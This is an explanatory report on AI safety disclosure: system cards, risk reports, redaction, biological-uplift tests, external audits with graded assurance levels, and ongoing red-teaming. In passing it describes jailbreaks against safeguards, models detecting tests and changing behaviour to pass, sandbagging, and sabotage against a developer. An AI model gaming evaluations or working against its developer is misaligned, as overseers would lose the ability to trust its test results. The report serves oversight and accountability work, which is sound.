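# Publishing AI safety results, with external audits and continuous red-teaming

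## What is published, what is audited and what is attacked

AI developers test their models before release. They check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for behaviour they never intended, such as lying. They also try to get past the model's safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing or enabling harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model writes, and checking who holds an account. A safety result is any finding from these tests, from a review of a company's practices, or from an inquiry into an incident.

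The developer usually runs the tests, keeps the records and decides what to publish, and it also wants to sell the model. Outsiders who want more than the company's word depend on three practices. The company can publish its safety results with the sensitive parts removed. It can let an independent body see the private material and report on it. It can also keep attacking its own safeguards after release, or pay others to do so.

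### How a result reaches the public

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, system cards often mention results but give little detail on how the company reached them. A risk report is more demanding. In it, the developer uses evidence to argue how much risk its models and practices pose. Under its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its models publicly available at the time and certain riskier ones used internally. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

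A warning in Anthropic's system cards led it to publish a separate risk report. The warning concerned AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for a model's ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) recounts that it warned in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but it did not want to rely on that judgement alone. In February 2026 it therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, which examined how much harm such a model could do if it worked against its developer.

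An external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices, can also publish the same finding. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside reviewers to receive a private version of a risk report and publish their own view of its reasoning, including any disagreements. Other evaluators test a model and publish the full report on their own websites. Their reports can contain facts that a company has little reason to advertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release and that it got four. NPR reports that AEF-1, the voluntary disclosure standard SecureBio follows, lists 20 business days or more as the time often necessary for an independent evaluation.

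### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), an early survey of company practices, recommends outside evaluation partly because it can help verify developers' safety claims. Distinguishing the terms is still useful because each activity needs different evidence.

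An evaluation tests a model. For the AI R&D threshold, someone gives the model research tasks and records how well it does. Verification means checking whether the evidence supports a claim, such as "this model does not cross the threshold". That may take a new test, or only a careful reading of the old ones. An external audit is wider in scope. An external evaluator uses information that is not public to judge the developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard. For example, the evaluator may check whether the company tested the version it released, tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and followed its own policy.

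In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some evaluations had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts, so a low score might not mean that the model was weak. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low and disclosed the gap voluntarily. An auditor could have found the gap by examining the private test set-up, but not from the scores alone.

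Audits vary widely in how much private information the auditor sees and in what the auditor checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has told its newest outside assessors they may receive source code, training and evaluation data, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). These assessors are embedded evaluators, meaning their staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic commissions a narrower audit roughly once a year, in which a third party checks whether the company kept its main procedural promises. Anthropic's policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that check, so a company could pass such an audit with a dangerous model on the market.

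An auditor can establish that a company ran its tests honestly and well, but even a thorough audit leaves open how the model will act outside those tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

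### Why the attacks go on after release

Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, government teams, or members of the public whom the company pays for each flaw they report (a "bug bounty"). An ordinary evaluation often gives every model the same questions so that people can compare the scores, whereas a red team looks for any failure it can find and changes its approach when an attempt fails. Red teams often look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so it is much more serious than one that unlocks a single answer.

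When a red team finds nothing, the result is evidence only about one version of a system, tested by one group of attackers for a limited time. The version, the attackers and the time available all change after release.

Safeguards change over time, and so do the systems a model can reach. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described filters that it would update regularly with material from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming, and a rapid procedure for retraining and retesting them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Old test results apply only partly to a retrained filter. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment whenever a developer trains a model further or connects it to tools or plugins, since a weakness that is harmless in a program that only writes text may matter a good deal once the program can act on other systems.

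Anthropic expects to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse strong enough, but it won't guarantee this because of what it calls "continually adaptive attackers". One of its stated goals is for its internal red-teaming to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Since this is still a goal, the company presumably thinks that outsiders may together find jailbreaks its own staff miss.

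### What companies hold back, and on what grounds

Sensitive information is material that a company or an evaluator withholds because publishing it could help someone do harm, weaken security, reveal trade secrets, or expose private or legally privileged data. A redaction is the removal of such material from a report before publication, whether the company or the evaluator asks for it.

The most obvious reason not to publish a safety result in full is that it could be misused. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific ways a model could help a skilled team create a new biological weapon, and to share them with policymakers. If the full analysis were published, such a team could use it as a guide.

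Security concerns the company's own defences. In 2024, Anthropic said its planned controls would include decoys for intruders, such as fake model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals the real ones has the model). It deliberately kept the description general, and a decoy is of little use once a thief knows which file it is. Some security information is sensitive only for a while, since describing a flaw is much less dangerous once someone has repaired it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it.

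Developers can withhold information on commercial grounds if competitors would want it. For example, Anthropic's outside reviewers cannot disclose a model's architecture, cost or size where these are confidential.

Finally, a company may withhold details for privacy or legal reasons. A record of attempted misuse may contain a real user's conversation. Export-control law or a contract with a partner may forbid the company from releasing a detail it would otherwise publish.

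These grounds for redaction often apply to important passages. How a company trained its model is a trade secret, for example, but readers need that information to judge whether the training rewarded the model for hiding things. Anthropic calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if the cuts leave out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. An external review is then compulsory, but only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's highest threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's leadership, its board or the trust that helps oversee the company decides whether a report is significantly redacted.

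Another way to handle the overlap is to let the evaluator explain how redactions affect its report. Apollo Research, one of the bodies now assessing OpenAI, has published the terms of its agreement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Readers still cannot see the evidence, but they know that it is missing and roughly how much the conclusions depend on it.

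### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The combination of publishing, outside checking and attacking goes back at least to July 2023, when seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming before all major public releases of new models, covering areas such as biological and cyber risks and models' ability to copy themselves. They also promised to publish reports on significant new models and to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, explaining that a system may still have some "even after robust red-teaming". KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted at the time that the companies had never before all agreed to let outside experts test their systems ahead of release.

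The introduction places no conditions on making the results of risk assessments public, but the commitment itself does. The companies will report their evaluations of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". In the same sentence, they commit to reporting the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, without that condition. All of this applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time.

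The eight commitments are weakest on auditing. The companies agreed to external testing, but nothing in the commitments entitles an outsider to see private evidence. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Ten months later, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed a second set of promises, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates to 21 May 2024. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the pledges on red-teaming and on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. It adds that each company will publish a safety framework and be publicly transparent about how it carries the framework out, but may hold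 back where openness would add to the risk or give away commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called this a limited commitment to transparency, which seems fair. The sentence does not make clear whether public benefit is weighed against both reasons or only the commercial one, and it names no one other than the company to do the weighing. The next sentence matters more for what came later, because it already paired redaction with private access in 2024. Under it, companies share the details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". On outside involvement in risk assessment, companies only have to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part.

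Company policies adopted the same formula. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to release key materials on the evaluation and deployment of models "with sensitive information removed", and to seek input from outside experts. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings on severe risks with each frontier model (a model at the leading edge of ability). This commitment may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026. By December 2025, twelve developers had published broadly similar policies, which METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included some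 intention about accountability, which could mean oversight by an outside body or only by the company's own board. Nine addressed when or how often to evaluate models.

### How the three practices depend on one another

A weakness in publication, auditing or red-teaming weakens the other two. A published result with passages missing is more useful once an auditor who has read those passages reports whether they matter, and an audit that nobody outside the company can read doesn't inform the public. Published results and audits describe a model and its safeguards on a particular date, so without continued red-teaming they become outdated with the next change to a filter or the next new tool. Only the developer sees the failures that red-teaming finds, including those it never repaired, unless someone publishes or inspects the list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces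 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers have identified safety loopholes that companies had missed, but critics of OpenAI's new programme object that its assessors work within very narrow limits and cannot read the staff's internal messages. Assessors who don't know what worries the company's own engineers have fewer ideas about what to attack, and less to publish.

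## Whether to publish a safety result: the arguments, applied to a biological-risk test

To test whether a new model would help a novice with dangerous biology, a developer can recruit people with little training, give half the model and the other half only the internet, set everyone the same task and have experts mark the work. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results "uplift". They compare against the internet because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds little to the danger.

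Anthropic has run several trials like this. In one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The assisted group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a similar comparison, using biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

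The developer can publish the harmless details of such a test, such as the size of the groups, and withhold those that could be harmful, such as the best plan that anyone wrote.

### What the developer can release and what it keeps back

The developer could release the test's design, the number of people or questions, the baseline (what experts or unassisted novices score), the model's score with its margin of error, the score that would count as worrying, and the method's known limits. It would normally withhold the questions, any laboratory protocols in the answers, and the transcripts of people's conversations with the model. A sample question with the dangerous parts removed is a borderline case.

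McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and proposed a standard for this kind of reporting in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and marked the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, the scores, the human baseline and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each where it reaches only a stated minimum. The first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own. Most of the criteria also apply to uplift trials, though such trials would need some additional ones.

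The criterion on thresholds shows how much readers need the developer's explanation to interpret a score. In the standard's worked example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A reader who saw only a score of 72% would not know that it can't settle whether the model has the skill.

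To show how a developer can publish a sample question, McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example with the pathogen and laboratory steps blanked out. They kept the outline of the task, gave the approximate length of the longer cuts, and noted that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. If a developer considers some other detail too sensitive to print, it can share that detail with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include the body's statement about it without losing credit for the omission.

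Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example of what a company releases. Both names refer to the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. Anthropic's threshold for novices, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Several of Anthropic's tests are relevant to this threshold, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, and two long tasks on planning how to obtain a virus.

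| Part of the result | What Anthropic published about its novice-level virology tests |
|---|---|
| Design | The purpose of each test and the outside organisations that helped build it |
| Sample | Average scores over repeated trials, but not the number of VCT questions |
| Baseline | Experts' average on the VCT: 0.221 |
| Score | 0.58 on the VCT; 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals for the VCT |
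| Threshold | Notable above 0.80 on the long tasks, and at or above the expert average on the VCT |
| Limits | Doubt that a related DNA-design test predicts working biology; some refusals even by a version trained without safeguards |
| Withheld | Questions, answers and conversations |

Mythos 5.1 passed every cut-off in the table. In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in its discussion of these tests it says only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic finds the question hard to settle with full confidence and applies the CB-1 protections as a precaution. It also disclosed that it had updated the VCT. Mythos 5 scores higher than Opus 5 on the new version (0.59 against 0.55) but lower on the old one (0.56 against 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and a reader who sees both pairs of numbers would probably agree.

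The card has gaps by STREAM's standard. Anthropic printed no sample question and referred readers to earlier system cards for detailed descriptions of the tests, which earns no credit because STREAM requires the information in one document. Anthropic also listed uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human-run results has an internet-only comparison group, the comparison this section began with. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, did include a section on a virology uplift trial.

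### What others gain from publication

Outsiders can find mistakes in published results. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three companies' reports against STREAM. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the VCT, the same as the older o1. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. Readers could trace the problem because OpenAI had stated the format, though it hadn't explained how the format might affect the scores.

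Outside reviewers have also scrutinised the card for Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they agreed with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's higher threshold for helping well-resourced teams develop novel weapons, but objected that this conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

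The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans received two to ten times more resources, a rough figure because it depends on comparing wages with the price of computing. Their proposed remedy, rerunning the test with larger allowances to show whether the score rises, would cost Anthropic little.

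The same card has a smaller problem. Anthropic says in its summary that it ran all the evaluations in that part on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it explains that several biology scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because the final model tended to refuse the questions. The second statement is more specific and probably correct. The difference matters to anyone asking how good the released model is at virology, and nobody outside the company could have raised it if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

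Other developers learn from published methods too. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the VCT but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no intervals, so each could improve its report by adding what it had left out. Published failures can be just as useful to other developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that others would check for the same gaps. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

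That case also bears on whether outsiders can check a company's promises. Anthropic's system card lists the protections for CB-1, including real-time filters, so a reader can confirm that the company promised them for this model. But the list doesn't show whether the filters were on. Outsiders can use published test scores to check whether a company applied its own threshold correctly, but they need incident reports to find out whether it then kept its promises.

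Governments could get much of this evidence privately, and several developers already share details with government institutes. Reed and colleagues argue that publication still helps because testing before release is sometimes severely rushed, so a wider group of experts may notice what the first group missed. McCaslin and colleagues add that good documentation can prevent too much caution as well as too little, and can give a government time to prepare. In Scale Labs' trial, for example, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and weapons, despite the models' safeguards. This result gives health ministries and regulators a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

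### When silence counts as bad news

If readers are suspicious enough, developers might publish even if no law requires it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions sellers will reveal what they know about the quality of their goods, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

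In a hypothetical example, five developers have run the novice test, and their models' risk ratings are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Outsiders know the five ratings but not which developer has which. Each developer wants outsiders to think its model is safe, and it may stay silent but can't lie.

If nobody publishes, outsiders treat every model as if it scored 50, the average. The developers with scores of 10 and 30 would look better if they published, so they do. The remaining scores are 50, 70 and 90, which average 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two scores average 80, so the developer with 70 also publishes, and everyone then knows that the remaining developer's score is 90.

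This depends on publication having no drawbacks. Suppose instead that publishing sets each developer back by the equivalent of 25 points, through staff time or methods that competitors can copy. The developer with 10 still publishes, which raises the average of the silent group to 60. The developer with 30 then publishes too, which raises it to 70. The developer with 50 would improve its standing by only 20 points, less than the 25-point loss, so it stays silent along with those at 70 and 90. Outsiders judge all three to be 70, so they overestimate the risk from the developer with 50 and underestimate the risk from the one with 90.

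The argument also depends on every developer having run the test. Suppose there are five more developers that never ran it. Outsiders can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding a result, and their best guess for an untested model is 50. Once the 10, the 30 and the 50 have published, the silent group contains the 70, the 90 and five untested models, with an average of about 59, so neither of the two risky developers gains by publishing. This problem arises in practice with uplift trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported an uplift trial. Readers had no good way to tell whether the other six had bad results or no results.

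Finally, readers have to notice when a developer hasn't published a result. In the example of five tested developers with free publication, suppose half the readers assume that any silent developer is average. If the developers with scores of 70 and 90 both stay silent, attentive readers rate them at 80 and inattentive readers rate them at 50. The average rating is 65, so even the developer with 70 does better by staying silent. Most people who use a chatbot have presumably never opened its system card, so the inattentive share is likely to be well above half.

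Each failure has a different possible remedy. A standard template and permission to redact make publishing easier. Requiring developers to list the tests they did not run would let readers distinguish models that weren't tested from results that were withheld. Public ratings can partly substitute for the reports for people who won't read them.

### Objections to publishing, and the replies

The most serious objection is that a report could help someone build a weapon. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to do harm. Several kinds of hazard on his list apply to the novice test. A transcript with a working protocol is hazardous because of the data in it, which redaction handles well. A high score contains no biology, but it may draw an attacker's attention to a model worth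 trying, and redaction does little to prevent that.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. People who find software flaws often disclose them because a company can write a fix and distribute it quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same holds for AI, where a defence may be slow, expensive or unavailable. The answer differs between parts of the novice test. Publishing the questions and protocols would mostly help attackers, because society can't quickly protect people against a new pathogen. The design, baseline and margin of error would give attackers almost no help in a laboratory, and defenders need them to judge the threat. A report that people easily got past a model's refusals helps both sides. A developer that can update the model and its filters can fix the problem before publishing. If anyone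 can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies, so the case for withholding the details is stronger.

Companies can also use this objection too freely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic redacted a separate incident from its report even though Claude, after reading the passage, judged it important and publishable in some form. Claude's judgment doesn't prove the redaction was wrong, but it is a good reason to let an outsider check the passage.

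A second danger of publishing is that the test stops working. Published questions can end up in the text used to train later models, which may then recite the answers. Anthropic described a related accident in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4. An early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up details of fictional scenarios from an earlier study of deceptive behaviour, because the study's published transcripts had entered its training data. If this happened with a biology test, the score would probably overstate the model's skill.

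Reed and colleagues reply that one sample question gives readers much of what they need while the rest stay private. This seems right, but it doesn't help with tests that are already public. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. These scores could reflect better models or answers memorised from published tests. To tell which, readers need to know how far the training data overlaps with the test, but Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found no company that adequately disclosed this.

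Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold some details of how testers prepared a model, since good prompts and tools may be valuable in ordinary products. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined described this preparation in full. A company can usually keep the method secret and still publish how much time and computing power it gave the testers, or let an independent body confirm that the effort was adequate.

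Much of what companies leave out is not secret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues took expert scores from published papers and added them to the chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of the VCT, so that comparison favors the model. Google DeepMind could have printed those expert scores without revealing anything secret, and readers would have had a very different impression of the results.

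A company's lawyers may also worry that if the company runs the novice test and records a bad result, someone who later suffers harm can use the record to show that the company knew of the danger. A duty to publish every result makes it even more tempting not to run the test. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the asbestos and energy industries promoted their products as benign even though internal research contradicted this. Most readers would see this as a reason to publish, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that the companies should have done less research.

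The best reply is to require companies to run the test, or at least to say publicly if they didn't, so that skipping it also has a downside. It is hard to say how often this incentive affects AI developers. The shortage of uplift trials in 2025 fits the theory, but these trials are also slow and expensive, which may be enough to explain the shortage.

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies publicise dangers because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. If customers think this way, the numerical example above no longer holds, because the developer with a 90 is happy to publish and readers can't infer anything in particular from silence. This motive is hard to rule out, but a detailed report is poor advertising. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that one of three chemistry experts scored the model's help 0 out of 4. Reviewers also found quantities wrong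 by a factor of ten or more, and figures for dose and yield that turned out to be guesses. A claim that a model is "too dangerous to release", without a baseline or a list of weaknesses, deserves much more suspicion.

The last objection is that partial publication may be worse than none because it falsely reassures people. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer could mislead readers without inventing any numbers, by choosing an easy test or by reporting only the version of a model that refuses to answer. A fixed checklist makes such choices easier to spot, but STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A report can get a full score even if the test is badly designed and the model is dangerous, so readers still have to judge the test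 themselves.

### Results with and without safeguards

The choice of model version affects what the test measures. Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, while testing the finished product shows how well the safeguards hold. A low score on the second test alone could mean that the model has little dangerous knowledge, or that it has a great deal but refused during the test.

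*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that most developers reported results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. According to the paper, OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but none with safeguards in place. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had written one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying it had found no meaningful uplift, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

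To show why both results matter, the team gave four models harmless questions about chemistry related to weapons, and then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference the knowledge test alone would not have shown. The team used the harmless questions as a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which it could not access, and its cut-offs for concern were arbitrary. The experiment supports reporting both numbers, but it should not be used to judge any of the four models, all of which are now old.

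Anthropic's practice in the Mythos 5.1 card is better than the one Bowen and colleagues described, but uneven. The company says it chose between versions with stricter and looser safeguards depending on each test's purpose. For cyber attacks, the card has one section on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards resisted attack. The biology part has no matching section on safeguards. For its argument that the protections keep the risk low, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 risk report.

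### How much developers disclose now

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, two of which are relevant here. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous abilities, uplift trials and outside testing, and information sharing includes technical disclosure and the reporting of serious incidents.

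| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| xAI | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The top three companies got better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk, and publication can't make up for tests that are weak or missing. The sharing grade is also a loose measure of how openly a company publishes safety results, because it also counts the company's position on regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence.

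The Foundation Model Transparency Index is stricter about disclosure but covers much more than safety, including training data, computing and the effects of a model after release. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues reported an average score of about 40 out of 100 for thirteen companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to publish evaluations of abilities and risks, but there were weaknesses in the methods, the involvement of outsiders and the reproducibility of the results.

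Part of the fall comes from a change in the measure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that this was the first edition to revise the original criteria, and the researchers also scored several companies for the first time. But some of the fall reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

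IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose than a developer racing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. For now, the companies seem to need only to look no worse than their competitors. If unravelling worked well, the more open ones would keep publishing to set themselves apart, and the others would have to follow.

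## How an external audit is built: a proposal for graded levels of assurance

Readers of a system card depend on what the company chose to publish. An external auditor can look at the rest, but the AI industry has no settled rules for how to run an audit or how far to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for companies whose AI systems are at most a year behind the best available. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each kind justifies. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that already test models for AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in audits becoming routine.

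### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a company claims that the filters on its public chatbot stop almost every attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit in a contract. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want the auditor to examine the whole company. An auditor who looks only at the chatbot could correctly confirm that the filters work but underestimate the danger, because the company may run an unfiltered version for its own researchers or supply one to a customer. Anyone who steals the model's weights can also run it without the filters.

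The auditor then needs a standard to judge the company against. It can be the claim itself, the company's own safety policy, the law or the industry's best practice. The standard is a weak point in the design because no detailed criteria are generally accepted, and existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much of what it must contain. If the policy is lax and the company follows it, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance.

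To check the filters, the auditor needs to switch them on and off, read the company's records of past failures and talk to the staff who maintain them. Companies can protect the most sensitive material by showing it only on their own premises or on monitored devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it. Suspicious readers likewise hold a developer's silence about its test results against it.

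Auditors should choose their own tests as well as check the company's. They should write down the questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and the company should agree not to train its models on the test material. In the example, the auditor would attack the filters, rerun some of the company's tests, and compare the official release procedure with what employees say happened. The auditor should also confirm that the filters tested are the ones running in the public product.

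The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. Its objections go into the record, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute. The company may also fix problems before the report comes out. This is good for safety, but it means published audits will usually look favourable. Readers should therefore check what the auditor found before the repairs.

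The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full report. The public gets a redacted version or a summary, and if the company writes the summary, the auditor attests that it is fair.

Because audits go out of date, an audit report should list the conditions its conclusions depend on. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would watch for changes in the product's behaviour. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to invalidate an audit's conclusions.

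### The four assurance levels

The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs below are estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who call them highly uncertain. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some private documents about that model | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
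| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals; safety arguments, incident records and decision records; staff in several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | The full internals of all models; training data; any system, process or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

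At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. In the filter example, the auditor could find that ordinary attacks get through or that the company's documents contradict its policy. The auditor could reasonably conclude that several weeks of testing turned up no serious failure, but could easily miss a dangerous ability that takes skill to draw out, or a written procedure that nobody follows.

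Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call level 1 an audit. METR declined to call its own early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered that work, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the release. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers also never saw the final version of GPT-4, which was better at solving problems than the versions they tested. A level 1 audit improves on METR's early work mainly because the auditor publishes a conclusion and states its scope.

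At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use, and looks for signs that the model is deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). These checks are enough to catch careless work, favourable results picked from many runs, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. The auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

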